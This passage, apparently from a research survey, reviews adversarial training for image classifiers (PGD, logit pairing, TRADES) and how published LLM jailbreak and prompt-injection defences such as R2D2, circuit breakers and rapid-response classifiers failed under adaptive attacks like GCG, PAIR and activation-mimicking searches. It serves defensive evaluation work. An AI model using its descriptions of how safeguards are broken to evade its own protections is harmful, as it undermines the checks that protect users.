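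Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random permitted change and repeats a small step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

α is the step size, and Π brings any colour value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit. With ε at 8 and α at 2, a value of 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stay there. If the gradient changes direction on the way, the next step can turn back, which a one-step attack cannot do.

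"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) per image. The model labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. A model trained on one-step attacks of the same size had no robustness to PGD.

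To check that the search was finding nearly the worst changes, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all close together. This is much better evidence than one failed attack, though an isolated worse change could still exist. They also published their code and invited others to break the models.

Small networks trained against PGD attacks sometimes gave the same label to every image, so robustness required larger networks. Each step of PGD also requires another pass through the network. When Kannan and colleagues scaled the method to ImageNet, training took about six days on 53 machines.

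### Broken defences and warning signs

Many other defences worked only by making the search for attacks difficult. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness and had been accepted at one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits set in each defence's paper.

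They designed each attack for the defence in question. Some defences, for example, cleaned the image with a step g that has no useful gradient, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier f. Because the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, g(x) ≈ x, an attacker can run the full defence forwards but pretend that g did nothing when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at g(x)

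The approximation is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it is accurate enough to find a harmful change. For defences that altered the image at random, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

Mądry and colleagues' model was one of the two that did not rely on this effect. Its accuracy under the new attacks was 47%, in line with the original claim.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing because of a poor search and not because the model is robust:

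- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient search missed.
- Raising the size limit does not raise the success rate, or an attack with no size limit still fails on some images.

A similar sign appeared in the tests on reasoning models, where ready-made jailbreaks succeeded against one BCT model more often than the attacker trained specifically against it did.

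Developers began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke another thirteen published defences, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive evaluations.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues started from adversarial training and added a term for consistency. Logits are the scores a classifier gives each category before it turns them into probabilities. Their loss is:

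L(θ) = J(θ) + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖ f(xᵢ; θ) − f(x̃ᵢ; θ) ‖²

J is the usual adversarial training loss on a batch of m images, f gives the logits, x̃ᵢ is the attacked copy of image xᵢ, and λ is the weight of the new term. Suppose a clean photograph gets logits of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, and its attacked copy gets 3 and 2. The classifier still labels the copy correctly, but the new term adds a penalty of (5 − 3)² + (1 − 2)² = 5.

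The reasoning was that labels teach a model only that the attacked picture shows a cat, while pairing teaches it that this is the same cat as in the original. Pairing was meant to make the model rely on features such as the position of the ears and ignore the attacker's changes. Unlike BCT, logit pairing has no frozen copy of the original model, so both sets of logits can change during training. The correct labels in J prevent the model from giving every image the same scores.

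On ImageNet, with ε at 16, adversarial training alone gave a white-box accuracy of 3.9%, and logit pairing raised it to 27.9%. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning each was designed to produce one particular wrong category.

### How a longer search undid the result

Engstrom and colleagues first took the attack code that Kannan and colleagues had published and raised the number of steps from 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The model chose the attacker's category for 98.6% of images and the correct one for 0.6%. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attack, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

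The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different models. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result for the released model but said their published figures came from models they had not released. The released model had also learned its labels from clean images only, whereas the paper mainly recommends combining pairing with adversarial training. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but not how far the original models' accuracy would have fallen.

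Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it lower and bumpier close to the original image. An attack that follows the gradient then makes slow progress, because the gradient's direction keeps changing. The attack needed more steps but still succeeded. The original test allowed only ten steps. A colour value that moves by at most 2 per step needs eight steps in the same direction to change by 16, so the attack had little room for changes of direction.

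They also pointed out that the training departed from the min-max objective, which calls for training on the changes that raise the loss most. For ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues instead trained on targeted attacks, which search for changes that make one chosen wrong category more likely. A model that resists being pushed towards one wrong category, such as "teapot", can still be easy to push towards another.

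Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested the method more fully in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* by training their own models. They included two variants proposed by Kannan and colleagues that take less computation and need no attacked images. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two random images similar, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε at 16, twice the usual limit. The long search used 100 random starts of 400 steps each.

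| Training | Clean images | 10 steps, one start | Long search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, labels on clean images only | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images attacked | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same with logit pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
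| Adversarial training, all images attacked | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| The same with logit pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing had the best score under the short attack and almost the worst under the long one, so a developer who relied on the short attack would have chosen a defence that hardly works. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its accuracy fell from 70.6% under the standard attack to 39.0% with more and larger steps, and to 5.0% with 10,000 random starts.

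Adversarial logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy here, slightly more than adversarial training did. But on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it scored only 0.8% under the long search. The training attacks on that dataset were targeted, which fits the criticism by Engstrom and colleagues, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Adding pairing to full adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the small gains they found were real or would disappear under an even longer search.

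### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right without an attack but gets wrong after a permitted change, because those images lie so close to another category.

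Lowering one part can raise the other. Suppose points on a line belong to two classes in alternating stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. By robust error alone, the useless classifier is better, much as a chat model that refuses everything has the best possible ASR.

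TRADES has one term for each kind of error and a setting λ to balance them. For several categories, the loss can take this form:

L(θ) = E[ CE(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · max_{δ ∈ S} KL( p_θ(x), p_θ(x + δ) ) ]

CE is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and the KL divergence compares the model's probabilities for the clean and changed images. If λ is very large, only clean accuracy matters. If λ is very small, the model minimizes the loss by giving every image the same answer.

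The second term is a consistency penalty like the one in logit pairing, but TRADES searches for the change that maximizes the penalty. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the search as a few steps of PGD on the KL divergence itself. Logit pairing finds its attacked images by a different criterion and measures disagreement only on those images, so its penalty misses any other permitted change that causes more disagreement.

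| | Logit pairing on ImageNet | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement it penalises | Squared distance between logits | KL divergence between probabilities |
| What the training attack looks for | A change towards one chosen wrong category | The change that causes the most disagreement |

Kannan and colleagues had considered a very similar method, virtual adversarial training, which is an older way of learning from unlabelled images. It also searches for the change that maximises the KL divergence and then penalises that divergence. They found that it improved on adversarial training on MNIST but that logit pairing scored higher, so they developed logit pairing instead. They based that choice on accuracy under attack, and the later results show how much such scores can depend on the attack's settings. A longer search might have favoured virtual adversarial training, but nobody appears to have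 rerun the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8, ten points above the best defence that Athalye and colleagues had examined. Their entry based on TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, has since listed the TRADES model at about 53%, a much smaller drop than that of logit pairing. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES training runs produce models that look more robust under PGD than they are under AutoAttack.

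The two methods also differ in their penalties, datasets and size limits, so their histories do not prove that the search was decisive. But the one-step and Tiny ImageNet results support that explanation, because in both cases a better search could break a model trained with a weak or misdirected one.

### The best result so far

Robust accuracy has improved slowly since then. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench lists 98 models for CIFAR-10 with ε at 8, the newest from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a large network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on that list. Its robust accuracy is about 74%, up from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. The leading model therefore still mislabels about a quarter of small photographs after changes that a person would barely see, even though the task has only ten categories.

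### Changes outside the training limit

These figures all apply to one kind of change, with a fixed limit on how much each colour value can change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8 is within the limit and makes a total change of 24,576. Changing ten of them by 200 makes a total change of only 2,000, but it exceeds the limit, so training never included it.

Robustness to the kind of change used in training gives only limited protection against other kinds. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, fooled the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues with changes that were larger at some pixels but hardly altered how the digit looked. The model's accuracy also dropped sharply when changes of the kind used in training slightly exceeded the training limit. It stayed fairly accurate in one test that limited the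 overall distance between the original and altered images, so some robustness carried over.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found that models trained against several kinds of change at once resisted each kind less well than models trained against that kind alone. Training against a single kind sometimes made a model more vulnerable to another. Similarly, in the experiments on misleading hints, training BCT on hints in four positions weakened its effect on hints at the start of the prompt.

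### From images to prompts

The clearest lesson for consistency training is that a short attack can't show whether a penalty on disagreement has made a model robust or only made attacks harder to find. Logit squeezing looked like the best defence on CIFAR-10 until researchers searched longer for attacks. A jailbreak ASR of zero after 40 attempts per request could likewise mean only that attacks are harder to find.

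The image methods, including logit pairing, also searched for new attacks throughout training, and logit pairing still failed. BCT, ACT and even OPCT use a fixed set of wrapped prompts. By the standards of image research, this is weaker training than the kind that produced the 0.6%.

Copying TRADES to fix this would be difficult, because prompts have no counterpart to ε. In the image experiments, S is a precise set, and an attack outside it doesn't count against the claim. With prompts, an attacker can add a story, a character, 32 biographical facts or 20 turns of conversation, and there is no agreed way to measure which of these changes are small. A developer can choose a set of wrappers and defend against the worst of them, but users have no reason to keep to that set.

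Changes to a prompt can also change its meaning. An image of a cat still shows a cat after every colour value moves by 8, so the right label stays the same throughout S. But a search for the added text that most changes a chat model's answer might add "Never mind, what is the capital of France?", and the model would then be right to give a completely different answer. A search over prompts therefore needs a judge to decide which differences are harmful, and the judge's accuracy limits how well the defence can work.

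Searching for attacks is also harder with prompts than with images. An attacker can slightly change a pixel's colour value in the direction the gradient indicates, but can't change a word by a small amount. When Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times, it reached nearly the same loss each time. No comparable check exists for jailbreaks, so a failed search is weaker evidence of robustness for a chat model than for a classifier.

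A chat model has an easier task than an image classifier in one respect, because it can refuse every harmful request, while a classifier has no answer that is always safe. This may be why some consistency-trained models resisted nearly every jailbreak in their tests, while the best image classifiers still fail on a quarter of attacked images.

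## Earlier language-model defences under unseen and adaptive attacks

Earlier defences for chat models could also refuse any harmful request, but most still failed against new attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded at least 71% of the time against every defence and over 90% against most.

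Consistency training was not among the 12, so what these results predict for it depends on how closely it resembles the defences that failed.

### Training on one optimized attack

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models. They also trained a model, R2D2, against only one attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG adds a short string of characters to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to improve the string until the model starts to comply.

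GCG took about 20 minutes to produce a single prompt, too slow to run from scratch at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and went on improving them as the model changed. At each step they took eight prompts from the pool, ran five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updated the model to lower this loss:

L(θ) = −log( 1 − p_θ(t | x) ) − log p_θ(r | x) + L_chat(θ)

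x is the attacked prompt, t is the compliant text that GCG is trying to produce, r is a fixed refusal, and L_chat is the usual loss on ordinary conversations. If the attack raises the probability of t to 0.9, the first term is 2.3. If the probability is only 0.1, the term is 0.1.

Unlike BCT and ACT, R2D2 therefore used an attack that adapted to the model throughout training. The table compares its ASR with that of Zephyr 7B, a similar model without the defence.

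| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Fixed jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR, rewrites revised after each reply | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, a broader search over such rewrites | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP prompts made for another model | 69.3% | 54.3% |

Training removed 92% of GCG's successes but only 18% of PAIR's and 9% of TAP's. An attacker did not have to adapt to R2D2, since prompts prepared for a different model still worked more than half the time (last row).

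R2D2 did gain some resistance to jailbreaks written by people, although it never trained on them. Their success rate fell by about four fifths. One possible reason is that these jailbreaks, like GCG, usually leave the harmful request in plain words, whereas PAIR and TAP reword it. But R2D2 also resisted prompts that a language model had written without any search, of which 7.2% succeeded, so rewording cannot be the whole explanation. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need to include several different attacks.

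*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports much better transfer for a defence that selects a few attention heads and rescales them. When GCG was the only attack in training, the defence rejected 97.2% of attacks on average. When trained on plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4%, almost the same as when trained on three kinds of example (96.6%). All three versions had over-refusal rates of 10% to 11%.

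A low average ASR can hide a model's weakness to one family of attacks. R2D2 had the third-lowest average ASR in HarmBench, but TAP still succeeded against it on most requests. The result for plain requests is also relevant to the Gemini experiment by Irpan and colleagues, which had no control trained only on clean prompts. If the *AttentionSwitch* findings carry over, such a control might have resisted many jailbreaks without being trained on any.

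### Disrupting the harmful answer

Attackers can disguise a request in endless ways, but every successful attack ends in a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the internal states that produce such answers, whatever prompt led to them. Their main method, representation rerouting (RR), has this loss:

L(θ) = c_s · max( 0, cos( h_θ(x_s), h_θ₀(x_s) ) ) + c_r · ‖ h_θ(x_r) − h_θ₀(x_r) ‖

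x_s is a text with a harmful answer, x_r is a text the model should handle as before, and h gives the activations at chosen layers. The first term pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original direction. If the original activation is (3, 4), moving it to (4, −3) brings the cosine to zero, and the term then stops pushing. The second term keeps the activations on other text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

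ACT moves a model's activations on a wrapped prompt towards a good example. RR moves activations on a harmful answer away from a bad example, so it needs no list of wrappers. Its training therefore can't leave out an attack family, but it can leave out a kind of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained versions on one category of harm each, training on a narrow category such as cybercrime transferred less well to other categories than training on a broad one.

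They applied RR to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and combined it with other methods to make a second Llama model, Cygnet. The averages below cover nine attacks and the plain request. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Mistral: original | R2D2 | Mistral: RR | Llama 3: original | Llama 3: RR | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
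| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

RR did much better than R2D2 against PAIR and slightly worse against GCG, the attack used to train R2D2. RR hardly affected scores on general ability, although the Llama model refused 6.2% of ordinary user queries, up from 2.2%.

In an input-embedding attack, the attacker replaces words with lists of numbers and adjusts them freely. This requires the model's weights, and the result need not correspond to any text a person could type. Zou and colleagues call it an unrealistically strong threat. Their results on it were therefore impressive, but a month later Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the attack's success rate to 100% with a few simple changes. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that three changes were enough and worked on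 both released models.

Success with such an attack does not by itself show that ordinary jailbreaks would work, but plain-text attacks also succeeded. The experienced red teamers described earlier broke the Llama version of RR on about half of requests over several turns. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, so that finding lies outside their claim. Nasr and colleagues later trained an attacker that reached 100% success on HarmBench requests with single prompts, which does fall within the claim.

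*Revisiting JBShield* also describes attacks that search for a harmful answer while keeping the model's activations close to those for a harmless prompt, and reports that they systematically defeat defences based on internal states. Nobody appears to have tried these attacks against ACT. They would be a natural test, since on two models ACT seemed to work largely by shifting activations in a single direction.

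### Repairing the defence after each new attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that some new attacks will succeed. They gave a defence a few successful examples of an attack and measured how well it then blocked other attacks of the same kind.

Their best method works as follows:

1. Collect one successful example of each known type of jailbreak.
2. Ask a language model to imitate the example for other harmful requests, making about 1,000 attempts per type.
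3. Fine-tune a separate classifier on these imitations and on harmless queries, and let it block suspicious prompts before they reach the chat model.

The test covered six types of jailbreak, including PAIR, requests written in cipher and gradual escalation over many turns. Averaged over three chat models, the method cut attack success by 99.6% on new examples of the observed attacks and by 93.6% on altered versions. It blocked only slightly more ordinary queries than before.

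Each of the altered versions that Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution" is a variant of an attack the defence had already seen. For example, the classifier might train on a cipher that shifts letters and then be tested on Morse code, or train on PAIR prompts and then be tested on PAIR prompts with misspellings. None of the test attacks came from a wholly new family, so the 93.6% figure is not evidence about unseen families.

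Using more imitations made the defence much more effective. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time with only the original example, repeated many times, and 1.3% of the time with 1,000 attempts at imitation. Chua and colleagues had found something similar with BCT, where many wordings of one hint transferred far better than a single wording.

If new attacks will sometimes succeed, the developer needs to know how much harm each one does before the repair. A rough estimate is:

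harm from a new attack ≈ r × ( t_detect + t_repair ) × h

r is the number of harmful answers per day, the two times are the days needed to notice the attack and to block it, and h is the average harm per answer. Suppose a new persona attack draws 50 harmful answers a day, and the developer takes six days to notice it and one to block it. The total is 350 answers. Cutting the repair to an hour would save fewer than 50 of them, while noticing the attack on the first day would save 250.

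By this measure, a defence can be useful even if it fails against every new attack family. If h is very large, even rare failures can make a defence inadequate. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response suits failures with low stakes. It would help little if a single answer gave someone the missing step for a weapon. They also assume that the developer can recognise harmful answers afterwards, but an attacker can make this harder by keeping a good jailbreak private and using it sparingly. A developer that has released a model's weights also cannot force anyone to install the repair.

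BCT could serve as the repair step. Gautam and colleagues trained a model against a persona in about 12 minutes on one GPU, and the imitation method could supply the wrapped prompts. But BCT changes the chat model, and in several experiments it lowered exam scores or made the model refuse more harmless requests, so the developer would have to check for such damage after every repair. Changing a separate classifier is safer when the repair is urgent, because it leaves the chat model alone.

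### Twelve defences and stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with whichever of four methods they expected to work best: gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human attackers. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Type of defence | Defence | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
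| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences in different ways. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a prize competition, and in every scenario at least one of them succeeded. On a subset that allowed a direct comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

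The three defences that train the model are the most similar to consistency training. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions hidden in the text it is processing, which is also the aim of BCT and ACT in the prompt-injection experiment. MetaSecAlign's ASR rose from 2% on fixed attacks to 96% on adaptive ones. Shah and colleagues found almost the same increase for BCT on Qwen3-8B under prompt injection, from 2.5% to 94.4%. The ACT version did only somewhat better, at 59.3%.

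Circuit breakers failed completely against jailbreaks, while ACT kept the attacker's success rate to 1% or less on three of five models. These results are harder to compare because the two attackers had different advantages. Against circuit breakers, Nasr and colleagues rewarded the attacker partly for raising the probability of a chosen harmful answer, so it got feedback on its progress even if the model kept refusing. Against ACT, Shah and colleagues' attacker learned only from a judge's score of the finished reply.

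Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores were uniformly low at first, but it improved rapidly after finding a few prompts that partly worked. The defence would have looked robust if the attacker's training had stopped early. Shah and colleagues' jailbreak attacker had only 45 updates, so its scores of zero against ACT could come from this early phase.

Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson from training-based defences as from image classifiers, which is that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. They argue that only searching for new attacks during training has given meaningful robustness, and then only to the kind of attack searched for. R2D2 fits this claim, since it held up against GCG attacks, which it searched for throughout training, but did badly against rewrites. BCT and ACT train on fixed wrappers, so by this reasoning they should do worse than R2D2. Yet ACT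 resisted PAIR-style attacks far better than R2D2, perhaps because its training wrappers were themselves PAIR rewrites.

By 2026, researchers had largely accepted that defences should be tested against adaptive attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims, and the ACT and OPCT experiments on reasoning models included adaptive attackers from the start. In those experiments, however, the teams attacked models they had defended themselves, and the circuit-breaker case shows how much an outside team can find with a few changes to the original attack. No outside team appears to have published an attack on a consistency-trained model.

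### The attacker's costs

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. This is the usual standard in computer security, and they argue that a defence offers no deep protection if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster. A developer may still value a defence that takes a day to break, because most people who try a jailbreak give up quickly. Nasr and colleagues also recommend detectors as a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

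*TRACE* (2026) offers a simple measure of this benefit:

cost per success = average effort per request / ASR

The defence's value is the effort needed to successfully attack the defended model divided by the effort needed for the original. A ratio of 1 means the defence made no difference.

One can apply this to Shah and colleagues' results by assuming that the attacker used all 40 attempts on every request. The effort is then the same with and without the defence, so the ratio is the original ASR divided by the new one. BCT multiplied the effort per successful jailbreak by 1.5 on Gemma (ASR fell from 88% to 57%) and by 3.3 on Qwen3-8B (100% to 30%). The attacker never succeeded against ACT on Qwen3-8B, so that ratio has no finite estimate, but the upper limit of the ASR's 95% confidence interval is 4%, which would make the ratio at least 25. For prompt injection against BCT on the same model,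 the ratio is only 1.02.

The jailbreak ratios are probably too low, because a real attacker would stop at the first success and so make far fewer than 40 attempts on an undefended model. The ratios also exclude the resources used to train the attacker.

The number of attempts is a crude measure of an attack's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts computation instead. One PAIR attempt requires a reply from the target plus about 2 × N × L operations for the attacker, where N is the attacker's number of parameters and L is the number of tokens it reads and writes. With 7 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens, the attacker uses about 14 trillion operations. One GCG step runs 128 candidate prompts through the target, so 40 GCG steps and 40 PAIR attempts use very different amounts of computation.

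Cost per success can also make a defence look better than it is, because attackers reuse what works. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of requests in a given area. If finding one costs $10,000 and it works on 1,000 requests, each success costs about $10, and anyone who copies it from a forum pays almost nothing. Persona attacks are especially easy to reuse because one character description can go in front of any request, which is how DAN spread.

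The effort an attack requires therefore matters most in combination with the speed of repair. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to find a reusable jailbreak and the developer needs 3 days to notice and block it. If this cycle repeats, the model is exposed for 3 days in every 33, or about 9% of the time. A defence that triples the search time to 90 days lowers the exposure to about 3%, even though every search eventually succeeds. If many attackers searched at once, they would find jailbreaks much more often and the benefit would be smaller.

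None of the consistency-training experiments measured how long an attacker would need to find a persona that works. Researchers could measure this by running an attack on both the original and the defended model until it finds a persona that works on, say, half of a set of new requests, and recording how long each search takes.
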